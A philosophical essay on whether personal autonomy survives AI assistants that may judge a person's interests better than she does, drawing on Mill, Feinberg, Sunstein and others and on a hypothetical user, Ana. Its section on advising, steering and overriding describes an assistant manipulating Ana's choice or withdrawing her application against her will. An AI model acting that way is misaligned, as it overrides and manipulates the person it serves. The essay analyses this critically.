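# Human autonomy when AI advisers judge better than people do

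## The question and its terms

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgment and values. Liberals think competent adults should have wide room to do this, and one of their oldest reasons is that a competent adult usually knows their own interests better than anyone else does. John Stuart Mill published the best-known defence of this claim, the best-judge premise, in 1859. The premise compares people with other people. Friends see only part of a person's life and officials see less, so the person usually knows more than they do. That may not be true of an AI system with several years of records covering most of what someone wrote, bought and measured. If the system came to judge that person's interests better than the person does, the premise would fail for them, and the case for letting them decide would have to rest on something else.

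### Ana's decision

Ana, a hypothetical 41-year-old, has a secure job handling claims at an insurance company. She is leaning towards leaving to retrain as a physiotherapist, which would take three years and most of her savings. Her AI assistant has years of her messages, health data and spending records. From these it can tell that she sleeps badly before working days, has dropped two evening courses, and often writes to her sister about wanting to be useful to somebody. Suppose the assistant, which aims only at her good, concludes that she would be better off staying. Suppose also that it is right more often than she is on decisions of this kind.

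Ana's welfare is how well her life goes for her. Some philosophers think welfare consists of pleasant experience, others think it consists of getting what one wants, and others think it consists of a set of goods, such as friendship and achievement, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. How much the assistant can claim to know about Ana's welfare depends partly on which view is right. A record of her sleep and pulse is fairly direct evidence of how she feels, but almost no evidence of whether a hard-won degree at 44 would be an achievement worth three bad years.

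Ana's interests are whatever would make her life go better, and they can differ from her preferences, which are what she now wants or chooses. If she wants to be a physiotherapist because she believes the hours are regular, and the only jobs near her are weekend shifts, her preference rests on a mistake and retraining may not be in her interests. The best-judge premise is about interests, and Ana may be wrong about those even if she knows better than anyone what she wants.

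Autonomy is more than having many options or getting what one wants. An assistant that offered Ana forty courses would not make her more self-governing. Neither would one that enrolled her, without asking, in the course she would have picked, because she would get what she wanted without using her own judgment. Autonomy also differs from felt autonomy, the term psychologists use for the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's values. Ana could have that experience in full after a choice that the assistant had quietly arranged.

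### Advising, steering and overriding

The assistant could act on its conclusion in three ways, from mildest to harshest. It advises Ana if it gives her reasons, for instance by telling her that people in her position often fail to finish, showing her what she wrote when she dropped the evening courses, and saying that it thinks she should stay. It steers her if it leaves every option open but arranges the choice so that she is more likely to stay, for instance by listing the costs of the course first, or by drafting a warm reply to her manager about next year's projects and leaving it ready to send. It overrides her if it makes the decision against her will, for instance by withdrawing her application or refusing to pay the deposit.

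The line between advising and steering is blurry. An assistant can steer someone with a true and relevant fact about drop-out rates by saving it for eleven at night at the end of a bad week. An assistant also has to list pros and cons in some order, and it starts to steer when it picks that order for its effect on what the person will do.

Ana can also yield to the assistant voluntarily. She defers if she accepts its verdict instead of working the matter out herself, and delegates if she asks it to decide or act for her. When she delegates, it matters a good deal whether she can still take the decision back.

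Paternalism is interfering with or bypassing a person's judgment for their own good. Begon's survey of the philosophical debate, *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, starts from Gerald Dworkin's standard definition of paternalism as interference against a person's will, defended by the claim that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. Begon adds that it usually comes with the assumption that people "are not the best judge of their interests". Withdrawing Ana's application is a clear case of paternalism. Steering can also qualify, since Begon includes manipulating people into a choice as well as preventing one. Honest advice does not qualify, because it affects Ana's decision only through her own judgment.

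Whether others may interfere with a choice depends largely on whether it is voluntary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that others should leave an adult's voluntary choices alone, whatever their consequences, but may protect people from harm caused by their own involuntary choices. This position is called soft paternalism; hard paternalism also allows interference with voluntary choices. In the standard example, from Mill, a person is about to step onto a rotten bridge, and a bystander may stop them to make sure they know its condition. An assistant would be in the bystander's position if it held Ana's deposit to a college for an hour and told her that the college had lost its licence.

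Begon describes how that could justify a great deal of intervention, even though it looks modest. Feinberg's conditions for a fully voluntary choice are demanding: no coercion, knowledge of the relevant facts, an undisturbed state of mind, sound reasoning and careful thought. Few decisions meet them all, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. An assistant with access to Ana's sleep data and messages would find her tired, upset or misinformed about something on most days, so it would rarely lack grounds for stepping in. Richard Arneson, whose objection Begon reports, points out that a person's settled values may include a taste for impetuous decisions and a dislike of long deliberation. If Ana has always been like that and is content with it, an assistant that makes her slow down imposes somebody else's way of living.

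### Four reasons to leave the choice to her

Four kinds of reason support leaving the decision to Ana, and only one of them depends on her knowing best.

The best-judge premise is that a person judges her own interests better than anyone else does. If we let her choose because her choice will then probably turn out well, the same reasoning favours letting an AI assistant choose once it judges her interests better than she does.

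Choosing also develops Ana's judgment, because people learn to weigh risks and understand what they care about partly by making decisions and living with the results. She doesn't have to choose well to benefit, since people also learn from their mistakes. But the benefit does depend on whether making large decisions improves people's judgment, which is an empirical question, and on whether Ana's judgment is still worth improving when a better one is always available. That second question depends partly on whether she will ever have to decide without the adviser, just as losing the ability to drive matters less to someone who will never have to drive again.

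Another argument is that choosing is itself part of a good life. A career that Ana picked might be better for her than the same career handed to her, even if every working day were identical. This argument does not depend on her knowing best either, but it is still a claim about her welfare, so an assistant that truly knew her interests would take the value of choosing into account. It might conclude that she should pick her own career and leave her pension to the assistant. How much of her life she ran would then depend on how much choosing the assistant judged to be good for her.

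Finally, the decision may be Ana's by right. Anti-paternalists complain, in Arneson's phrasing, that interference puts a person's good above her right. Begon discusses a more exact version, in which Ana's autonomy gives others a reason not to act on their distrust of her judgment, even if that distrust is justified. On that view, the assistant could have a better record than Ana and still have no licence to act against her. Of the four reasons, this is the one that improvements in AI are least likely to weaken. Its main difficulty is explaining why a right should hold when respecting it leaves its holder worse off. Few people treat the right as absolute. Begon notes that even firm opponents of paternalism argue only that it is presumptively wrong, and that many who resent interference in their own lives also think the state should forbid the sale of heroin and require seatbelts.

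How strong these reasons need to be depends on what the assistant proposes to do. If it can persuade Ana, she still makes the decision herself, with the benefit of its better knowledge, and nobody has to choose between her welfare and her autonomy. The hard case is when she hears the advice, understands it, and still wants to go.

### Where AI stands

Parts of Ana's situation already exist. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, which its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, the same month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month, then on December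 2 opened them to those paying $20 and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whichever accounts the user connects. Muse and Dots can also access logins and calendar entries, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

An agent that can send Ana's email and spend her money is able to override her, whatever its makers intend. OpenAI measures its agents on more modest tasks. Forlini describes LifeVal, an evaluation the company introduced in November, which covers things like finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Tasks of this sort include booking Ana's course, but not working out whether she should take it.

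Forecasting is the aspect of such systems' judgment that researchers can measure most cleanly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters put probabilities on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. That is a statistical tie (p = 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93 times in 100). The bots had been 1.25 points behind in the spring and 20.03 behind in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual humans still lead, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

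Other results are consistent with this. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the results on this separate benchmark fit parity between AI and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) better than they fit an AI lead. That comparison is looser than the Metaculus one because it extrapolates from human predictions collected in 2024.

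The tournaments cover public events, so these scores don't show that an AI knows what is good for Ana. Metaculus's examples of typical questions from the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Many people write about such things, and each question gets an answer on a known date.

Ana's question is different because she wants to compare what will happen *if* she retrains with what will happen if she stays. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if this, then what?" questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think that AI still trails the top superforecasters on such questions. Even a good conditional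 forecast might mislead Ana. People who leave secure jobs at 41 may be mostly those with savings or a well-paid partner, and if so, their happiness five years later is weak evidence of how leaving would affect her. She needs a causal forecast, which is hard even to check. The institute's researchers are trying to check such forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with Ana's career.

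Even an assistant with perfect causal forecasts would have to know what each outcome is worth to Ana. In a made-up example, staying is worth 50 on a scale of how well her life goes, qualifying as a physiotherapist is worth 80, and she has a 60 per cent chance of qualifying. If dropping out would be a setback that left her at 20, retraining has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, and she should go. If dropping out would crush her and leave her at 0, the expected value is 48, and she should stay. The right choice depends on how bad failure would be for Ana in particular, even though the forecast is the same in both cases. Tests of how well AI predicts individual people may come closer to measuring this, but no forecasting tournament has ever scored a question on it.

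## Mill's argument that people judge best for themselves

In 1840, nineteen years before Mill's *On Liberty*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described in *Democracy in America* a government that would take over people's lives in order to look after them. He thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" didn't fit it. He imagined a population of equals, each absorbed in small pleasures and living apart from the rest, under a power he called "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would foresee their needs, manage their main concerns and work willingly for their happiness, provided that it alone decided what their happiness was. Unlike a parent's authority, which prepares a child for adulthood, this power would keep people in "perpetual childhood".

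The citizens Tocqueville describes have few complaints, and many of them regard the arrangement as a benefit. He objected that they would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. He thought this happened mainly through control of small things, which frustrates people every day until they stop exercising their will, whereas a rare command on a great question leaves most of life alone. Electing the guardians would not solve the problem, because people who had given up running their own affairs would choose their rulers badly. Tocqueville argued that no emperor had ever attempted such control because earlier rulers had too little information and too weak an administration to direct each subject personally, and because their subjects' ranks and conditions were too unequal.

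Mill had reviewed this work at length. He drew on Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman who wrote a treatise on the limits of the state in the 1790s, for an account of what people lose under such a government. In *On Liberty*, Mill quotes Humboldt's doctrine that the proper aim of a human being is the fullest and most harmonious development of their powers, which Humboldt thought required freedom and a variety of situations.

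### Two arguments for one principle

Mill defended the principle that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Coercion here includes the pressure of public opinion as well as the law. Mill's final test was utility rather than abstract right, and he understood utility broadly, to include people's interest in improving. He therefore had to show that people do better overall when others leave them to decide, and could not simply reply that Ana's career is hers by right.

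He gave two main arguments, in separate chapters, and either could succeed if the other failed. The argument from knowledge comes in chapter 4:

1. An adult has a greater interest in their own well-being than anyone else has, except perhaps people who love them.
2. An adult has far better means than anyone else of knowing their own feelings and circumstances.
3. Outsiders who overrule an adult have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general and wrong for this person.
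4. Whoever has more at stake and better means of knowledge will usually decide better.
5. Where a decision chiefly affects one adult, whoever is likely to decide best should have the final say.
6. So that adult should have the final say.

Mill states the first three premises almost in these words and leaves the next two implicit. The first four are empirical, and the fifth is a moral claim about who should hold authority. In the second, Mill claims only that the ordinary person has better access to knowledge, with "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Ana can recall how she felt in the evening courses she dropped, and her manager cannot, but she may still fail to think about it. Mill was therefore happy for others to press even unwanted advice on people.

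Mill's argument shows at most that people *usually* judge best for themselves, but his principle allows no exceptions for competent adults. Suppose people decide well 70 times in 100, and officials would decide well for them only 60 times. Leaving people alone is then the better general policy. But if officials would get pension decisions right 90 times in 100 and people only 50, the same reasoning favours letting officials make those decisions. To rule this out, Mill needs to show that outsiders can't be trusted to pick the right exceptions.

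Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. This is partly a point about motive, since he thinks majorities mostly consult their own distaste and give little thought to the good of the people they restrain. His examples include Spain's ban on non-Catholic worship and the Puritans' suppression of music and theatre. The argument is strong against majorities that impose their morals, but weaker against an outsider who wants only the person's good.

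The argument from development, in chapter 3, does not depend on the person judging well:

1. People exercise judgment, foresight and self-control only when they choose for themselves.
2. These powers improve with use and weaken without it.
3. Having them in a developed state is a large part of living well.
4. So people who let others choose their plan of life lose something important, even if the others choose well.

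Mill adds a social benefit:

1. Nobody yet knows all the best ways to live, and a life that suits one person may stifle another.
2. When people try different ways of living, everyone else can see how they turn out.
3. So liberty benefits even those who have no wish to use it.

Mill supports his empirical claim that powers grow only with use with little more than a comparison to muscles. He also makes a value judgment, that developed powers are a large part of living well. He concedes that somebody might be "guided in some good path" without using their own judgment at all, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

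Mill's case for "experiments of living" is also empirical. He says only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them, so the benefit to everyone else depends on that minority and on others being able to see how the experiments went. He argues from human variety too. He says a coat or a pair of boots fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he thinks a life is harder to fit than a coat. The comparison is a good argument against making everyone live alike, but a weaker one for having each person choose, because a tailor with the right measurements may cut a better coat than the customer could.

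Chapter 5 applies the argument about development to government. Mill thought citizens should sometimes do a job themselves even when officials would do it better, because doing it educates them. His examples include juries, local government and charities run by volunteers. He also wanted the state to gather as much information as possible and share it widely, while leaving power dispersed. Under his plan, a central body with more knowledge than any town would advise the towns with great authority, but could force them only to obey general laws.

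Mill thought that concentrated power became more dangerous as the government became more competent. If the state ran the railways, banks and universities, he argued, the evil would be greater the more efficient the administration and the more able its staff, because nobody outside it would have the experience to criticise or check it.

### The exceptions Mill allowed

The principle does not cover children or others who still need someone to take care of them. Mill also excluded what he called "backward states of society", where he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at the people's improvement and achieved it. He thought liberty became the right policy once people could improve through free and equal discussion. Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. His exception fits badly with the argument from knowledge, because a foreign official knows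 far less about a villager's feelings and circumstances than an English neighbour knows about Ana's.

In Mill's bridge example, which soft paternalists use more broadly than he did, a bystander may seize the walker only if the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time for a warning. Mill allows this because the walker does not want to fall into the river. Where there is only a risk of harm, he holds that only the walker can judge whether the reason for crossing is good enough. Others should then warn the walker but not intervene further, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. He treats poisons in the same way. The law may require a warning label, because no buyer could wish not to know of the danger, but it should not demand a doctor's certificate for every sale. He also rejects taxes meant purely to make alcohol harder to get, calling them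 prohibition in a lesser degree. But he thinks the law is right to void a contract by which someone sells themselves into slavery.

Mill thought that knowing better could justify using force on someone when an outsider was certain of a fact the person would plainly have wanted to know, and there was no time to tell them.

### Which argument carries the principle

Scholars disagree about which argument the liberty principle rests on. Many say it is individuality, Mill's word for a life that expresses a person's own character and judgment. His *Autobiography* supports them by describing *On Liberty* as a textbook of a single truth, the importance of varied characters and of freedom for human nature to grow in many directions. Ten (2008), in *Mill's On Liberty*, treats individuality as the ideal that liberty ultimately serves. On this reading, Mill added arguments from usefulness because many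 of his readers did not yet share his belief in individuality. Ten points to Mill's view that people who hold a true opinion only on authority do not really know the truth, because they cannot say what supports it. Someone who followed excellent advice about their own life without understanding the reasons would be in much the same position.

Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, argues that Mill's ban on paternalism rests on claims about competence. Valuing individuality gives a utilitarian a reason to presume against interference, but a large enough benefit could outweigh that reason, so it can't explain why Mill's ban is absolute. Mill's fullest defence of the ban, in chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, appeals to who knows best. Turner finds the same pattern in Mill's other absolute rules. Mill thought that local authorities should always handle purely local business, because central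 government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things. In a letter of 1865 he wrote that no country should interfere in another civilised country's internal affairs, because it has no chance of understanding them properly. Mill also used competence to support a less liberal proposal, which was to give educated people extra votes.

Turner's reading explains why the ban is absolute and fits chapter 4 closely. But it also makes the ban depend on the claim that a competent adult is *always* the most likely to judge their own good correctly, which Turner admits is contentious. If that claim is false, Turner thinks Mill could give up the absolute ban and keep everything he says about free discussion, varied ways of life and a general presumption against interference. On the individuality reading, a better judge would not threaten the principle. But that reading does not easily explain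 why a single small interference is always wrong, since a person whom the law stops from buying one drug still has thousands of other choices to practise on.

### Hayek and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the argument from knowledge a new form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning rather than paternalism. Mill's outsider lacks facts about one person, whereas Hayek's planner lacks facts scattered among millions of people, each of whom has at most a small part of them.

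Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might hold, from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change quickly, and statistics tend to leave them out, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they know why.

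Better technology should make it easier to gather this knowledge in one place if the facts already exist in people's heads and the obstacle Hayek found is getting them to the centre in time. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had defended socialist planning in the 1930s, replied along these lines in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), arguing that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in under a second. This would solve the problem of calculation but not the problem of supplying the computer with facts. Cheap sensors and digital records have since supplied many facts that nobody could have collected in 1945.

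But some of the relevant facts may not exist until somebody acts. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek described competition as a way of finding out things that nobody would otherwise know. A shopkeeper, for example, learns what customers will pay by changing the price. Similarly, no record can show how Ana will feel after a month of treating patients, because it hasn't happened. Neither Ana nor her assistant can know this before she tries, so it gives neither of them an advantage. It is a reason to run a trial, such as a week at a clinic, which an assistant could recommend as easily as Ana could think of it.

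### Evidence that people misjudge their interests

Before AI, psychologists and behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from rational ones, produced the main challenge to Mill's premise that people judge best for themselves. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, used their findings to argue against Mill. In an essay for The New York Review of Books in March 2013, he quoted Mill's claim about "means of knowledge" and treated whether it was true as a largely empirical question.

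Many people give too much weight to the present, so they put off joining a pension plan, seeing a doctor or giving up smoking. They judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, so they may overestimate the danger of hurricanes just after one has struck. They are also too optimistic about themselves. In one study Sunstein cites, over 80 per cent of drivers believed they were safer and more skilful than the median driver. Only half of all drivers can be better than the median, so if these drivers were typical, at least 30 per cent of them were wrong.

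Mill could accept these findings and still hold that people know their own feelings and circumstances best. The findings count against his inference that people therefore make better decisions for themselves, because a person can know their own situation well and still misjudge the odds. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, adds that people also make errors about their own feelings, as when they wrongly predict that an activity or a purchase will make them happier or unhappier. If such errors are common, people have privileged access to how they feel now but much less to how they will feel later, and most large decisions depend on those later feelings.

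Mill's point about general presumptions still applies to this evidence. The driving study shows that many drivers overrate themselves, but it doesn't identify which ones, so an official who used it to overrule a particular driver might overrule a good one. Sunstein accepts a version of this point. Somebody who keeps putting off a diet may be failing to pursue their own goal, or may care more about good meals than about losing weight, and an official would find it hard to tell which.

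Partly for this reason, he prefers what he and the economist Richard Thaler call nudges, which steer people without removing any option. For example, an employer who enrols every worker in a pension plan is still acting on a general presumption, but workers whom it doesn't fit can opt out. Sunstein proposes that warnings, disclosure and defaults like this one are usually the best responses to such errors when nobody else is at risk. The philosopher Sarah Conly, whose book he reviewed in the 2013 essay, would go further and ban cigarettes.

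The usual reply is that officials make the same mistakes as everyone else. Sunstein thinks the best objections to paternalism concern welfare rather than autonomy. Officials may also overlook differences between people, discourage them from learning, and give in to lobbying. The economist Edward Glaeser had argued in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that human error may strengthen the case for limited government, because consumers have more reason to correct mistakes about their own purchases than officials have to correct mistakes about other people's. An industry can also mislead a few officials more cheaply than millions of buyers.

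Even the pension default was less effective than its early results suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed workers in nine American plans over a longer period and accounted for those who changed jobs and withdrew their savings. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income. The policy's designers were right that inertia keeps people out of pension plans, but they overestimated how much enrolling them would add to their savings.

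These replies, like Mill's argument, are comparative, and show that a person's errors justify interference only if somebody else would make fewer. Sunstein answers that the objections are too abstract to settle particular cases, because each depends on facts that may not hold. For example, an official may be free of lobbyists' influence and understand pensions better than most workers. The objection about learning is harder to answer this way, because people get no practice at decisions an official makes for them, even when the official is right.

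## Giving up one's own choices by consent

Officials who override people for their own good usually do so without asking, but people can also ask someone else to decide for them. Suppose Ana told her AI assistant to make all her decisions from now on, and to ignore her if she later objected. The assistant could then run her life with her permission, and it is not obvious that anyone could object to this as paternalism. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through the older and uglier example of a competent adult who agrees to become another person's slave.

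### Mill and the slavery contract

Mill thought the law should treat an agreement to sell oneself into slavery as void. That is awkward for an opponent of paternalism, because the sale is voluntary and mainly harms the seller. If the law may void the sale for the seller's own good, it is hard to see why it may not ban heroin for the same reason. If the law may not void the sale, courts seem obliged to return runaways to the masters they agreed to serve. Mill wrote only a few sentences about the contract, but philosophers have written a good deal about them, and Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990) is devoted entirely to them.

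Mill's argument in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* goes roughly like this:

1. We leave people's voluntary acts alone out of consideration for their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least endurable.
2. People who sell themselves into slavery give up every later use of their liberty.
3. So the sale defeats the purpose that justified leaving them free to make it.
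4. Once they are slaves, the fact that they stay is no longer evidence that they find slavery endurable, because they cannot leave.

He concluded that a principle meant to protect liberty gives nobody a claim to be "free not to be free".

The argument that freedom cannot include the freedom to give it up is not logically convincing. A king can use royal power to abdicate, and a parliament can vote to merge its country into a larger one. Dworkin adds in *Paternalism* (1972) that people who sell themselves into slavery still choose freely at the moment of sale, so the choice is some evidence about their interests. For example, a father who sells himself to pay for his daughter's operation may fully understand what he is doing.

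The fourth step is stronger. Mill had already written, in a passage on government and the economy that Dworkin quotes, that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only when the judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience. It does not hold when someone decides what will be best for them at a distant time and cannot reverse the decision "even after experience has condemned it". This fits Mill's argument from knowledge, because Ana cannot yet know how she will feel after twenty years of obeying orders.

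Mill saw that this reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from nearly any contract, except those about money. He reported Humboldt's view that agreements for personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring that they want to. Mill found this too simple, because people who encourage others to build their plans on a promise owe them something, even if the law doesn't enforce the promise.

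In his letters he also condemned "coolie" contracts, under which labourers bound themselves to work abroad for a fixed number of years, as a form of slavery. Since these contracts expired, permanence cannot have been his only objection. He seems also to have cared about how much power the employer had while the contract lasted.

### Freedom over a whole life

Dworkin's own solution was to consider a person's whole life. He thought the law could void the contract to protect the person's ability to make later choices, and he drew from this the principle that paternalism towards someone can be justified only when it preserves "a wider range of freedom" for them. The philosopher Andrew Sneddon similarly distinguishes the shallow autonomy of a single choice from the deep autonomy of ruling one's own life, and thinks we may sometimes limit the shallow kind to protect the deep kind.

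Dworkin also considered what people might agree to in advance. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. The crew were entitled to ignore him later, since he had asked them to guard against his changing his mind. Dworkin thought that rational people, knowing that they are sometimes weak or ignorant, would take out a similar "insurance policy" against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible mistakes. He accepted that such consent comes close to a blank cheque, so he wanted strict limits on it. Authorities would have to prove the harm and use the least restrictive remedy. He thought people might agree to a waiting period before suicide, but not to a ban on mountaineering.

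The goal of preserving freedom over a lifetime justifies too many restrictions. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, pointed out that cigarettes and fried food shorten people's lives and so reduce the total freedom they enjoy. One could reply that some freedoms matter more to a person than others, and that a man who loves fried food may lose more from a ban than he would gain from extra years. But then we are measuring how far he gets what he wants rather than how much freedom he has.

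It may also justify too little. A generous master might give a slave more options than the slave had as a free pauper. If we count only open options, the slave has gained, although the master could take them all away at any time.

Arneson instead separated freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which he understood as making one's own voluntary choices and taking responsibility for the results. On this view, someone can autonomously give up freedom. Mill came close to this position in his discussion of Mormon polygamy. He thought the practice reinforced women's subjection, but he was unwilling to suppress it by force because the wives had entered it as voluntarily as other wives enter marriage. Arneson concluded that a wife who had freely chosen such a marriage lived autonomously. Joel Feinberg disagreed with the wording, saying that she had autonomously chosen her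 life but that the life itself need not be autonomous.

Feinberg's correction matters for Ana. She could give her standing order after careful thought and in line with everything she values, but from the next morning her own judgment would no longer govern her life. Anyone who wants to respect her autonomy has to decide whether that means respecting the order or protecting the self-government it would end.

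### Consent and sovereignty

In 1974 Robert Nozick argued that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, since people who own themselves may give themselves away. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), a history of the idea, contrasts this with the view of another libertarian, Murray Rothbard. He held that a servant who obeys willingly is not yet a slave, and that the arrangement stops being voluntary once the servant changes their mind and the master resorts to force. Applied generally, Rothbard's argument would release people from any promise about their future conduct, though they might still have to repay money. Nozick's view gives promises more weight, but it lets consent given once override decades of later protest.

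People have sold themselves into servitude. Medieval Scottish law let a free man give up his liberty in court and barred him from recovering it in his lifetime. In China, Japan and Russia, self-sale was a major source of slaves, often because of poverty. In early nineteenth-century south-western India, some workers bound themselves to lifelong service so that a master would pay for their weddings. The master could mortgage their services but not sell them.

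The philosophers' disagreement about voluntary slavery was partly about how much a person would be handing over. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, who accepted voluntary slavery, thought it gave the master only a right to lifelong service. John Locke and Immanuel Kant, who rejected it, had in mind a master who could kill the slave or work the slave to death.

Feinberg gave voluntary slavery its fullest treatment in 1986. He thought each competent adult was sovereign over their own life, much as a state is over its territory, and could in principle give that sovereignty up. In his example, a sane and generous person might sell themselves into slavery to have ten million dollars paid to medical research. Feinberg still thought courts could refuse to enforce the contract, for reasons that don't involve protecting people from themselves. Because the sale is total and irrevocable, he wanted better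 proof that it was voluntary than for almost any other agreement, and checking would be slow, costly and paid for by taxpayers. To enforce the contract, the state would also have to hunt down runaways and prosecute anyone who sheltered them. The would-be slave would lose little if courts refused, since they could still serve the master for as long as they liked.

This is a good argument about nineteenth-century slavery, but it depends on facts that AI could change. An assistant with access to years of Ana's messages might easily check whether she was calm, well informed and consistent when she gave the order. If it already controlled her bank account and her diary, it could also enforce the order without anyone having to hunt her down. Feinberg would then lose his main practical reasons for refusing to hold her to it.

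Arneson defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism in 1980, but by 2005 he had rejected it. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he objects that Feinberg's principle puts a person's future self under the authority of the present one. Young people who start smoking because it suits their image may know that older smokers tend to regret it, yet Feinberg gives nobody grounds to stop them for the sake of their older selves. Arneson thinks governing oneself is only one important part of a good life, and that a "hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes leave a person better off. On that view, the law can void a slavery contract simply because slavery is terrible for the slave, but it has no principled reason to void a contract with a master who really would run the slave's life better.

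### Four tests for handing over a decision

These philosophers disagree about why the contract is wrong, but four features recur in their examples. The slave cannot take back the decision, and the decision covers everything. Slavery may also leave the slave unable to recognise mistreatment or protest against it. Finally, the master answers to nobody, so the relationship is one of domination even if the master is kind. Other arrangements have only some of these features.

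| Arrangement | Can the person take it back? | What does it cover? | Can they still notice problems and object? | Whom does the decider answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default | Yes, with a form | A slice of their pay | Yes, though many never look | Regulators and courts |
| One operation | Not once it is under way | One procedure | Not under anaesthetic | Medical regulators and courts |
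| Monastic vow | Yes, if the state doesn't enforce vows | Nearly all of daily life | Yes | A written rule and church superiors |
| Standing order to an AI | It depends on the order | Everything | Less and less, if they lose practice | Possibly only the company that runs it |

Almost nobody objects to the operation, though it does worst on two of the tests. The patient cannot stop the surgeon halfway through, but the arrangement lasts a few hours and the surgeon can lose their licence. So an arrangement can fail a test and still be acceptable if it does well enough on the others. The pension default does well on nearly every test, yet the worker may never have agreed to it. The tests measure how dangerous it is to leave a decision with someone else, not whether anyone consented.

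The monastery is the closest comparison to Ana's order. A monk promises to obey a superior in nearly everything for life, and Feinberg thought that enslaving oneself for religious reasons was no crazier than becoming a hermit in the desert. But a Benedictine novice lives under the rule for at least a year before taking vows, which partly meets Mill's demand for present experience. The abbot must also keep the rule, and where the state does not enforce the vows, a monk can leave.

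Ana could give the order in two forms. If she tells the assistant to run her life until she says stop, the arrangement is something like joining a monastery without the trial period or the rule that monks live under. She could improve it by starting with a year's trial and having somebody outside the company review what the assistant does. If she tells it to ignore her objections, she is closer to Odysseus, but he was guarding against one known danger, and the crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island. An assistant that refused to unlock a gambling site before morning would be doing something similar. An order to ignore every objection for life isn't limited to a known danger and has no end point. If Ana said after three years that she hated the arrangement, the assistant could not dismiss this as the weakness she had warned it about without also dismissing the best evidence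 that the order had been a mistake.

### Choosing not to choose

Most delegation is nothing like slavery, and Sunstein (2014) defends it in *Choosing Not to Choose*. He mainly argues that declining to choose is itself a choice. A driver who follows a satnav's route has decided not to plan one, and forcing the driver to study a map would override that decision. Sunstein calls this kind of forcing choice-requiring paternalism. He does not object to asking people to choose if they can accept a default instead.

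Sunstein holds that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on the burden of making the decision and the harm from getting it wrong. Suppose Ana spends four hours a year comparing home insurance and still overpays by the equivalent of two hours' wages. If an AI assistant needs none of her time and overpays by one hour's wages, she should let it choose, because she then loses the equivalent of one hour's work instead of six. Sunstein adds that people also learn and develop their own preferences and values by choosing, which may be a reason to choose for themselves even when they lose more time or money that way.

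Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a system would buy household goods for them without being told to, and found that most preferred to choose for themselves. Harvard undergraduates were the exception and overwhelmingly welcomed the idea, according to *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's book. Sunstein thought the students might be younger and more comfortable with the technology, but Doerfler suspects they were richer. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47 per cent of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency, or could do so only by borrowing or selling something. For them, an automatic $20 purchase in the wrong week is a real problem. If he is right, people need to be able to reverse a decision quickly, because a refund next month would not help them pay this month's rent.

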